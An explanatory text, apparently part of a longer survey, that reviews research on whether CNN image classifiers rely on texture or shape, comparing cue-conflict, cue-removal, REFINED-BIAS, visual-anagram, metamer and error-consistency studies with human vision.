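High accuracy on filtered images of one class does not show how the classifier would label images of other classes after the same filtering. A filter that keeps only mesh-like frequencies might make a photograph of a dog look like a screen too. If so, the 94% accuracy would partly reflect a pattern the filter created.

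Wang and colleagues also compared classes on new kinds of images, a test that doesn't depend on filtering the pictures. Most of the frequency sets they found corresponded to textures. On photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects, the classifiers did better on the classes with such sets than on the others. On cartoons, paintings and toys, which often lack the original texture, the classifiers did worse on those classes.

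## Texture or shape: which cue decides the classification

Feature visualisation can't settle whether a CNN classifies photographs by texture or by shape, because it shows what a unit detects but not how much the unit contributes to the label. InceptionV1 computes each class score as a weighted sum of 1,024 averaged activations. Suppose one of these comes from a unit that detects dog outlines and another from a unit that detects fur, and both equal 2 for a photograph of a Labrador. If their weights for the Labrador class are 0.1 and 1.5, the outline adds 0.2 to the score and the fur adds 3, even though the visualisations of the two units could look equally convincing.

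Visualising the class output doesn't help much in separating texture from shape. If the visualisation contains both fur and a dog's head, both probably raise the score, but it doesn't show which would decide the classification if a photograph contained one without the other.

Researchers therefore alter photographs and record how the labels change. What they measure depends on the alteration. Suppose a classifier adds up points for each class. A cat's shape is worth 2 points for "cat", a cat's fur is worth 3 for "cat", an elephant's skin is worth 3 for "elephant", and every class without evidence has 1 point. A cat with an elephant's skin is labelled "elephant", by 3 points to 2, but a cat with no texture is still labelled "cat", by 2 points to 1. The classifier gives texture more weight than shape, but it can recognise a cat by shape alone.

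*Preference* is which cue decides the classification when two cues indicate different classes. *Reliance* is how much accuracy falls when one cue is removed and the rest of the image is kept. *Sensitivity* is how well a classifier recognises a class from one cue alone. In the toy example, removing texture leaves only shape, so the same test measures both reliance and sensitivity, but a real photograph without texture still has colour and a background. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also distinguishes preference from reliance, and much of the dispute over texture bias comes from treating these two as one quantity.

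### Setting shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether CNNs recognise objects mainly by shape or by texture. The usual account was that the layers combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. But CNNs could still classify photographs with scrambled shapes and did badly on sketches, which suggested that texture mattered more.

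The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. When they reduced these to black silhouettes or edge drawings, the networks' accuracy fell much further than people's. This is weak evidence for a texture bias, because the networks had learned from photographs and might fail on any drawing, whichever cue they normally use.

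To get round this problem, they made *cue-conflict images*, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another but still look somewhat like photographs. They used style transfer, which extends the texture synthesis of Gatys and colleagues. It searches for an image whose Gram matrices match those of a texture image, such as a close-up of elephant skin, while some of its activations stay close to those of an object photograph, such as one of a cat. They made 1,280 images, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of categories, and left the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category out of the analysis, which left 1,200.

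Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled the same images, and the researchers mapped their 1,000 classes to the 16 categories. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, then

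$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

These differences are large, and two control experiments support the figure for humans. People told to answer by shape answered almost exactly as people given neutral instructions had. Those told to ignore shape and answer by texture still gave many shape answers, so they seem to find shape hard to ignore.

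A third control replaced style transfer with a simpler method, filling the silhouette of one object with the texture of another on a white background. People still preferred shape, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. So the size of the bias depends on how the images are made, even if its direction is mostly the same.

It also varies between copies of a network. Kim and colleagues later ran the cue-conflict images through many classifiers and obtained almost the same value for ResNet-50 but only 26% for AlexNet, possibly because they used a differently trained copy.

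The formula excludes every answer that matches neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. They also define texture broadly, as any region whose statistics are the same throughout. For animals, the texture images usually show skin or fur. For man-made objects, they often show many copies of the object, so the "bottle texture" is an image of many bottles. A network that labels a bottle-textured cat "bottle" may therefore have recognised the contours of a bottle, but the test counts this as a texture answer.

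### Training on repainted photographs

If ImageNet networks prefer texture because texture is enough to classify ImageNet, making texture useless should change that preference. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph takes on the style of one of 79,434 paintings, chosen at random. A lemur's outline usually survives, but its fur becomes brushstrokes unrelated to the class.

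The repainted dataset seems to remove most of the useful local texture. BagNets limited to 9-pixel patches had the right class among their top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% of repainted images after training on those. A ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on repainted images after training on them, compared with 16.4% for one trained only on ordinary photographs. The network trained on repainted images also reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training on them, but it had started from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so this figure doesn't show how much it learned from the repainted images alone.

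Training on the repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network was also more robust to most kinds of noise and distortion, though not to blur. Since the architecture was the same, Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from the ImageNet photographs rather than the network's design.

The 81% may overstate how much the network learned about shape, because it was trained to ignore textures added by style transfer, and the textures in the test images were also added that way. The researchers reduced this overlap by using different style-transfer methods for training and testing, and the retrained network also gave more shape answers than the ordinary one on filled silhouettes. But a network can ignore texture without recognising objects by the arrangement of their parts, and Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Anagrams Reveal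 Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that stylised training hardly improved that ability.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Burgert, Stoll and two colleagues, raises three objections to the cue-conflict images. The texture often includes colour and pieces of contour. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background, so the texture class occupies more of the image than the shape class. The icons that people clicked on showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

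The filled silhouettes give some support to the objection about the background, since they confine the texture to the object and the networks' texture bias was weaker on them. But an outline is also easier to see against plain white, so the background may not be the only reason the bias was weaker.

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance instead of preference. They took 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories and removed one cue at a time:

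- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up the contours of small parts.
- **Texture:** they smoothed the image with an edge-preserving bilateral filter.
- **Colour:** they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each photograph once, either unaltered or in one of these versions, and chose its category from written names instead of icons. The measure of reliance is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals, so a low value means the classifier depends on the missing cue.

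| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
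| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They think the earlier experiment may have mistaken this reliance on local shape for a reliance on texture.

Newer networks generally depend less on local shape, though not all do. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN, and EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 are CNNs designed to need little computation. The ViT, a vision transformer, had almost the same profile as the ResNet-50 with modern training, so using a transformer doesn't by itself change the pattern. CLIP, here also a transformer, had the profile closest to people's.

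The scoring rule makes the networks look somewhat worse than they are. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a total probability above 0.5, while people just chose a category. When the researchers instead took the category with the highest probability as the network's answer, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.36 without local shape instead of 0.28, and ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.75 instead of 0.65, almost the same as the 0.76 for people.

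### Medical and aerial images

The cues that a network needs also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the standard ResNet-50 on five sets of medical images and five sets of aerial and satellite images, and compared the results with five collections of ordinary photographs. Because the tasks have different numbers of classes, they corrected for guessing:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{altered}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

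If accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 in a task with two equally common classes, chance accuracy is 0.5 and $R$ is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, which means the network has lost half of its above-chance accuracy.

On ordinary photographs, shuffling again reduced accuracy the most, while smoothing and removing colour had little effect. The medical networks depended more on colour, which makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue, where colour helps with diagnosis. Results differed a good deal between the medical datasets. One consists of greyscale chest images, so removing colour changed nothing. On the retina images, the network was right only 58% of the time before any changes, so it had little accuracy to lose.

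The aerial networks depended more on texture and colour than the others did, and less on local shape. Many of their classes, such as fields and residential areas, are repeated patterns. Some of this apparent reliance on texture may be reliance on small shapes, because a car or a roof seen from above can be only a few pixels wide, and smoothing may erase its outline along with the surface detail.

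On the aerial images, networks that started from ImageNet weights in some cases had up to 20% smaller losses from smoothing or greyscale than networks trained from scratch, and up to 7% greater losses from shuffling. Every network was a ResNet-50, so these differences come from the images and the training.

### How much each alteration removes

The values of 0.28 and 0.80 are not directly comparable because the researchers removed more local shape than texture. They scored texture by the amount of fine detail and by how much brightness varied inside 11-pixel windows, and shape by how well edges matched those of the original. The bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture score, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 0.18 of the shape score.

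The filter also works over areas about 12 pixels wide, so stripes or spots much broader than that can remain. A network that recognised leopards by their spots might therefore do well on the filtered images.

A further problem is that the shuffle damages texture as well as shape. The pieces of a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. The share of windows of width $w$ that fit inside a piece without crossing a seam is

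$$\left(\frac{37-w+1}{37}\right)^2$$

By this calculation, 61% of windows 9 pixels wide are left uncut, compared with 32% at 17 pixels and 2% at 33 pixels. A pattern that needs 33 pixels is therefore nearly always cut, whether it is the curve of an ear or a tuft of fur. The texture score was 1.00 for both shuffled and intact images because it measures only fine detail and variation within small windows, so it can't detect damage to coarse textures.

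By the same calculation, 33% of the 33-pixel windows stay intact in the 3×3 grid, where pieces are about 75 pixels wide. Whole parts such as a dog's head may also fit in one piece. The drop from 0.83 to 0.28 shows that the standard ResNet-50 needs structure larger than the finest details but often smaller than the whole object. It does not show that this structure consists of contours rather than textures.

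Cutting up an image also adds straight lines. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. For an 8×8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 0.54, compared with 0.07 for the full shuffle. Nearly half of the loss therefore appeared without any shuffling, although the lines also interrupt some contours. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.91 with the lines and 0.35 with the full shuffle. Newer networks may therefore do better partly because they tolerate artificial lines. Some of them were also trained on images with erased or replaced rectangles, which resemble shuffled images more than ordinary photographs do.

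The choice of photographs probably made the networks look less dependent on texture than they are. For most categories, the researchers chose the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. These are likely to contain several strong cues, so a network can lose one and still classify the photograph correctly. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average score was only 0.62 without texture and 0.24 without local shape. The full set also requires finer distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, so the selection of photographs may not explain the whole difference.

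The network nevertheless depended more on local shape than on texture, as measured here, in 88% of ImageNet classes. The exceptions include zebra, corn, guacamole and stone wall, for which it relied unusually little on local shape, as one would expect of classes whose patterns are still recognisable in pieces. They also include bath towel and Chesapeake Bay retriever, for which it relied unusually strongly on texture.

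Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues at once from ordinary photographs, which helps with the problem of redundant cues. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to chance when only colour remained. This supports their ranking, but the unequal strength of the filter and the shuffle affects this test too. There is good evidence that smoothing harms an ordinary ResNet-50 much less than cutting the image into small pieces does. The stronger conclusion, that the network relies on local shape instead of texture, depends on calling everything that the shuffle destroys "shape".

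### Measuring each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues object instead that the cue-conflict score does not show how well a network uses either cue. If a network gives the shape answer for 8% of the images and the texture answer for 2%, its shape bias is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A network with 80% shape answers and 20% texture answers has the same shape bias, though it recognises each cue ten times as often. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, even if it has not become better at recognising shapes.

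When the networks could choose among all their ImageNet classes, an average of 4% of their answers on cue-conflict images matched the shape and 21% the texture. The rest matched neither, so the shape bias described only a quarter of the answers. When the researchers counted only the categories used in the test, shape matches rose to 20% and texture matches to 30%. This restriction can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, removing "rabbit" from the list makes it look as if the network had recognised a cat.

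People also had trouble recognising the cues in these images. When 22 people tried to name both cues, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that style transfer often fails to produce a recognisable texture. If so, the strong human preference for shape would be partly due to poor images.

That explanation is probably incomplete. In the original study, people recognised almost all of the texture images when they saw them alone. The texture becomes hard to name in the combined image, perhaps because style transfer damages it or because the shape interferes. If the shape interferes, the low score for texture is a result of the human preference for shape, not a flaw that hides that preference.

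Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate images. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral, with 300 images for each. A shape image shows white contours on a black background. A texture image shows rearranged patches from inside the object, without its outline. People correctly classified 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images.

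To measure sensitivity, the researchers look at where the correct class comes in the network's ranking of all classes. If it has rank $r_i$ for image $i$, then

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

For three images with the correct class in 1st, 2nd and 100th place, $S$ is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts both 2nd and 100th place as wrong. The researchers compute $S$ separately for shape and texture, and define texture preference as the texture value divided by the sum of the two values.

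A standard ResNet-50 is almost equally sensitive to shape (about 0.56) and texture (about 0.57). Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 (0.50 in their table of sensitivities), compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. They consider the lower value more faithful, and consistent with the finding that ResNet-50 does not depend strongly on texture.

The two values don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. REFINED-BIAS never tests conflicting shape and texture cues in the same image. The toy classifier recognises a cat from either cue alone, so REFINED-BIAS would give it a texture preference of 0.5, even though it chooses texture every time the cues conflict. Kim and colleagues define preference as a ratio of sensitivities, so a value of 0.5 doesn't show which cue a classifier would follow in a conflict.

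Texture preference also depends on the choice of classes. If harder textures lowered the texture sensitivity of ResNet-50 from 0.57 to 0.40, its texture preference would fall to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.56), or 0.42, even though the network had not changed. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing networks on the same images than for deciding whether a single network is biased.

Such comparisons show why it helps to measure shape sensitivity separately from shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues had trained one ResNet-50 on ordinary and repainted photographs together, then on ordinary photographs alone. Its ImageNet accuracy was 76.7%, slightly higher than a standard network's 76.1%. Kim and colleagues reported that its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 23%, compared with 22% for the standard network, but that its shape sensitivity had risen from 0.56 to 0.68. Judging by the cue-conflict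 score alone, one would conclude that the repainted images had no lasting effect. Conversely, one adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 74% but a shape sensitivity of only 0.43.

Among CNNs with different architectures but similar training, those with larger receptive fields tended to be more sensitive to shape (rank correlation 0.94) and less sensitive to texture. BagNets, which have the smallest receptive fields by design, had the lowest shape sensitivity, at 0.05 to 0.24. This supports the shape test, because BagNets can't use large shapes. But in most of the other networks the receptive field already covers much or all of the image, and networks with larger receptive fields usually have more layers, so the correlation doesn't show that receptive field size itself causes the difference.

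Kim and colleagues also checked whether REFINED-BIAS gives the results they expected for ResNet-50s trained in different ways. By this measure, training methods that should encourage the use of shape did raise shape preference, while the cue-conflict images and the method of Burgert and colleagues gave less consistent results. This agreement with expectations can't fully validate REFINED-BIAS, because one purpose of such a test is to find out whether this kind of training makes a network use shape more.

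### Where the three tests agree

The findings on texture bias conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues count the contour of each bottle as a local shape. Both results fit a network that depends heavily on local structure and much less on the arrangement of the whole object. The standard ResNet-50 chose the texture class for 78% of the cue-conflict images where it chose either the texture or the shape class, and it kept 83% of its accuracy when each photograph was cut into nine pieces and shuffled. The REFINED-BIAS results are compatible with this but add little evidence, because the shape images contain both the object's outline and the contours of its small parts.

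The tests suggest that these networks use shape as well as texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape in 22% of the resolved conflicts, did fairly well on smoothed photographs, and recognised many objects from white contours on black, although these look nothing like its training images.

All three tests also fit Hermann and colleagues' finding that training can greatly change a ResNet-50 without changing its architecture. On REFINED-BIAS, for example, some modern training methods raised its shape sensitivity from 0.56 to about 0.85.

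## How the networks' vision differs from human vision, and what training changes

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, in an area about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length, so they move their eyes several times a second and put the glimpses together. A standard image classifier receives the whole image at one resolution, applies the same filters at the edges as in the middle, and computes its label in a single pass, without taking a second, closer look at any part. "The CNN fixates on texture" is a figure of speech meaning that the network relies on texture, so changing the texture would change the label. It doesn't mean that the network directs its gaze, as a person does when fixating on a patch of fur.

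Short experiments remove part of this difference. People in the cue-conflict study usually had too little time for an eye movement, and still strongly preferred the shape, so eye movements during the test don't explain the human preference for shape. Eye movements earlier in life could still have helped to create it, since people spend years looking at objects from many distances, often out of the corner of the eye.

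### Recognising an object by the arrangement of its parts

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on pictures with little or misleading surface detail. VGG-19's five most probable labels included the right one for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but for only 2 of 40 outline drawings and 2 of 20 photographs of glass figurines. Its most probable label for a glass goose was "web site". People had no trouble with any of these pictures. When the silhouettes were changed to white on black, VGG-19's top five included the right label for only 7 of the 40. The contours had not changed, so the drop must come from the colours.

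The researchers also filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object. VGG-19 gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class for 23 of them. The shape's class had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. Neither cue worked well, since VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 images and the texture for 4. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same line of work, oversimplifies this result when it says that the networks classified by texture.

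Baker and colleagues suspected that VGG-19 recognised silhouettes by local contours, such as the claw of a hammer. They took six silhouettes that it had classified correctly, including a camel and a violin, and rearranged the parts. VGG-19 still ranked the right label among its top five for five of the six. Ten students, who saw each picture for one second and wrote down a name, identified 23% of the scrambled objects and 97% of the intact ones. Unlimited viewing time raised their score on the scrambled objects only to 37%. The researchers also made the opposite change, keeping the overall shape but giving the contour a sawtooth edge. People still recognised the objects easily, but VGG-19 no longer classified them correctly.

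Baker and colleagues conclude from this that such networks have no access to global shape, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. The test used only six objects, and the network had five guesses where people had one. The correct label was also on average 2.26 times as probable for the intact silhouettes, so the arrangement did have some effect. The sawtooth edges also add fine detail, which may disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

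Doshi and colleagues designed a stricter test with *visual anagrams*. An image generator produced 72 pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scores on a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. A classifier that used only the pieces, not their arrangement, would give both pictures the same label, so it could never score. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81.

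| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches, class labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, class labels | – | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP networks in the table are all vision transformers. People viewed each picture for 750 milliseconds, and the best of the 86 networks came close to their score. Rearranging the pieces creates new contours along the seams, and a network could score well by recognising these locally. The BagNets' results are evidence against this explanation, because they did poorly even though a small patch can straddle a seam.

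Requiring both answers to be right exaggerates the differences. If a network had the same, independent chance $p$ of being right on each picture, its score would be $p^2$. On that assumption, ResNet-50 would be right on 41% of single pictures and SigLIP on 88%. The pictures also imitate black paintings on a grey background, so a network trained on photographs could fail because the style is unfamiliar.

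A second analysis by Doshi and colleagues makes style a less likely explanation for ResNet-50. At every layer, the network's activations were more similar for two pictures made of the same pieces than for two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained on images with text, the opposite was true in the later layers. Since all the pictures share one style, style alone wouldn't produce this contrast.

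### Images that are equal only to the network

Anagrams test for a difference that researchers have thought of in advance. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used a method that doesn't require such a guess. A *metamer* is an image that differs physically from another but produces the same response. Networks have metamers because their arithmetic discards information. For example, the edge filter (−1, 0, 1) gives 0.7 for both the pixels (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the pixels (0.2, 0, 0.9), because the middle pixel has no weight. The rectifier then changes the filter's response to any light-to-dark edge to 0, however strong the edge is. Later layers cannot recover what an earlier layer has discarded, so the set of images that produce the same response can grow from layer to layer but never shrink.

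The search for a metamer resembles unconstrained feature visualisation. It starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the activations of a whole layer match those for a chosen photograph. If they match at one layer, they also match at all later ones, and the network gives both images the same label. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of randomly paired images matched each other.

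About 20 people per experiment then sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. If a network ignored only what people also ignore, the participants should have recognised both. They recognised metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photographs. But their accuracy was close to chance for metamers from the last layers of ten networks, including five trained on larger datasets. Many of these metamers look like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so learning from class labels isn't the cause.

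Most other networks could not recognise metamers generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 either. This suggests that much of the difference between a network's perception and a person's is specific to that network, not shared by all CNNs. People could have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can test this, because generating a human metamer would require full access to a brain's activity. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and architecture greatly reduced the effect in networks, so recognition doesn't have to produce it.

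Adversarial training, one of these changes, made metamers significantly easier for people to recognise in all the vision networks tested, though those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random noise of the same size didn't have this effect. Adding a smoothness penalty when generating the metamers helped, but less than adversarial training. The penalty changes only the generated image, so the network still responds to the noisy image as it does to the photograph.

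Changing the architecture also helped. When a stride or pooling step skips positions, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, an error called aliasing. An AlexNet with smoothing before these steps had much more recognisable metamers in its middle layers than an AlexNet whose first stage imitates the visual cortex, although the two were equally robust to adversarial attacks. The improvement was small in the last layers. This fits the earlier evidence that stride and pooling produce some but not all of the noise in feature visualisations.

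Robustness itself does not seem to make metamers recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (rank correlation 0.31). Scores for predicting brain activity also did not distinguish the networks with recognisable metamers from the others. Even perfect metamers would not show that a network can recognise anything, because a network that copied its input unchanged would have them too.

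### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Two observers who each classify 80% of images correctly may fail on the same images or on different ones. *Error consistency* measures how much their mistakes coincide beyond chance. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies and $c$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, then

$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_{\text{chance}}}{1-c_{\text{chance}}}\qquad c_{\text{chance}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

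If two observers each classify 80% of images correctly, chance alone predicts that they will agree on 68% of images, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if one observer chose "cat" and the other "truck". If the observers actually agree on 84% of images, $\kappa$ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A $\kappa$ of 0 means their mistakes coincide no more than chance predicts.

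*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced the measure and found that CNNs of different architectures made very similar mistakes, while the agreement between CNNs and people was little better than chance. Even CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that researchers had promoted as the best model of the primate visual system, behaved much like a ResNet-50. The metamers, by contrast, differ from network to network. This may be because networks respond alike to pictures that resemble their training photographs but differently to optimised images like the metamers, which no training set contains.

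Geirhos, Narayanappa and Mitzkus (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared people with a wider range of networks on 17 sets of altered images. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets. Their agreement with people on individual images still lagged, but it often improved when the training set was 10 to 1,000 times larger. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark for networks trained on images from the web, reports $\kappa$ values between 0.15 and 0.45 and describes the remaining differences as quite large.

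These values are hard to interpret because $\kappa$ usually cannot reach 1. Suppose a person classifies 95% of images correctly and a network 70%. They can agree on at most 75% of the images, since the network misclassifies at least 25% that the person gets right. Chance agreement is 68%, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.07/0.32, or 0.22, even if the network also misclassifies every image the person gets wrong. A low value may therefore reflect a gap in accuracy more than a different way of seeing. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes a proposal to rescale $\kappa$ to its possible range for this reason, but uses the standard version.

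People don't always agree with one another either, so it is fairer to compare a network's $\kappa$ with the agreement between two people than with 1. Small samples also make $\kappa$ less precise. For two unrelated observers who are both 80% accurate on 160 images, $\kappa$ would typically differ from 0 by about 0.08 by chance. A difference of a few hundredths between two networks means little without an estimate of this uncertainty.

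### Shared illusions

A grey square looks darker on a white background than on a black one, even though it sends the same light to the eye in both cases. Some networks err in the same direction. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained small CNNs to remove noise from photographs, sharpen blurred ones, or both. Because these networks output an image, researchers can directly measure how light or dark the square is in the output.

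A simplified sharpening filter shows how this can happen. It gives the middle pixel a weight of 1.5 and each of its two neighbours a weight of −0.25, which leaves a uniform area unchanged. A grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.75 between two black pixels and 0.25 between two white ones. The filter restores contrast that blur has removed from photographs, and the illusion is a side effect. Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that any system that performs basic visual tasks on natural images may show such illusions.

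The researchers tested five brightness illusions. The outputs of three networks with two hidden layers shifted in the same direction as human perception in 14 of 15 cases, and those of three networks with four hidden layers did so in 12 of 15. A 17-layer denoising network did so for only two of the five illusions, and the shifts were very small. The small networks also reproduced several colour illusions, at least in direction. When the researchers simulated experiments in which people adjust one colour until it matches another, the results suggested that the networks' illusions may differ considerably from human ones.

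The networks that matched human judgements best were small and trained for tasks very different from recognising objects, so sharing an error with people is weak evidence of seeing as people do. The results don't show whether an ImageNet classifier has the same illusions, because none of these networks is a classifier, and a classifier outputs labels rather than an image.

### When only the shape-bias score changes

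Most attempts to make networks' vision more like people's have tried to reduce texture bias, and have usually measured success by the cue-conflict score. Training on repainted photographs raises that score greatly, but the improvement mostly disappears on other tests. Doshi and colleagues found little or no improvement on the anagrams, and Feather and colleagues found that people recognised these networks' metamers no better than those of ordinary networks.

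Changing the test images can raise the shape-bias score without any change to the network. Doshi and colleagues used a version of the cue-conflict images in which the texture covers only the object, not the background. Shape bias rose across their 86 networks by about as much as stylised training had raised it on the standard images. They also mapped which parts of an image influenced a network trained on repainted photographs. These were often small, textured fragments rather than the whole object.

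The augmentation that Hermann and colleagues used also raised the cue-conflict score of a ResNet-50, but that result alone doesn't show a change beyond that test. Augmentation may have wider effects, since other ResNet-50s with modern training did better on white contours and shuffled images. The gain on shuffled images, however, may come partly from a tolerance of cut-up pictures.

### Training that follows infant vision

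Newborns see blurred, pale images with little contrast, and their vision sharpens over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues imitated this sequence in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025). They used decades of measurements on people to estimate how sharpness, colour vision and sensitivity to contrast develop from birth to age 25, then altered the training images to match. In one version, each pass through the training set corresponded to two months of life. All tests used normal, sharp images.

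On ecoset, a set of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the new training, DVD-P, raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A stronger, balanced version, DVD-B, had a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the strongest, DVD-S, had a shape bias of 0.90, which is within the human range. DVD-B also raised shape bias substantially in eight other architectures, including both CNNs and transformers.

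The increase in shape bias came mainly from simulating the development of contrast sensitivity, rather than from blur, which earlier work had concentrated on. In a series of runs with a baseline shape bias of 0.34, developing sharpness alone gave 0.41, while developing contrast sensitivity alone gave 0.73. The method simulates low contrast sensitivity by removing the waves in an image whose strength falls below a threshold. Lu and colleagues observe that strong contrasts mostly preserve the structure of an object and weak ones mostly contain texture. Early in training, the network is therefore trained on images with much of the texture missing, which makes the method more similar to other ways of suppressing texture than the comparison with infants suggests.

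When the researchers used the same levels of sharpness, colour and contrast in random order, the network gave fewer shape answers, particularly in the middle and later parts of training. This suggests that the method works partly through the order of the changes, and not only by mixing degraded images into the training set.

Lu and colleagues chose their three versions after a search that compared shape bias and accuracy, so the high scores partly reflect tuning to the cue-conflict test. This objection applies less to a test of abstract shapes. Each of its 6,874 images contains a simple shape formed by the elements of a scene, much as a cloud can look like a face.

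| Network | Answers that name the hidden shape |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50, DVD-P | 16.4% |
| ViT-L, the best standard transformer tested | 17.1% |
| ResNet-50, DVD-S | 36.2% |

The strongest version clearly improved in more than its shape-bias score, and the paper also reports better resistance to image distortions and adversarial attacks. The milder DVD-P gained a lot of shape bias but did about as well as an ordinary transformer. Even 36% is far below human performance, since people recognise such shapes effortlessly, according to Lu and colleagues.

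### Changing the pooling or adding language

A method that needs much less computation leaves every filter unchanged and retrains only the last layer. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) spread out the positions that the max-pooling windows compare in a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. With a dilation of 2, a window three positions wide takes every second position and so spans five. The researchers expected this wider reach to shift the network towards global shape.

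The receptive field formula barely supports that expectation. A standard ResNeXt-50 has one max-pooling layer, after a first layer with stride 2. The pooling layer normally adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels to the receptive field, and with the wider window it adds 2 × 4 = 8. The wider window therefore gives every later unit only 4 more pixels, and the deep units can already depend on the entire image.

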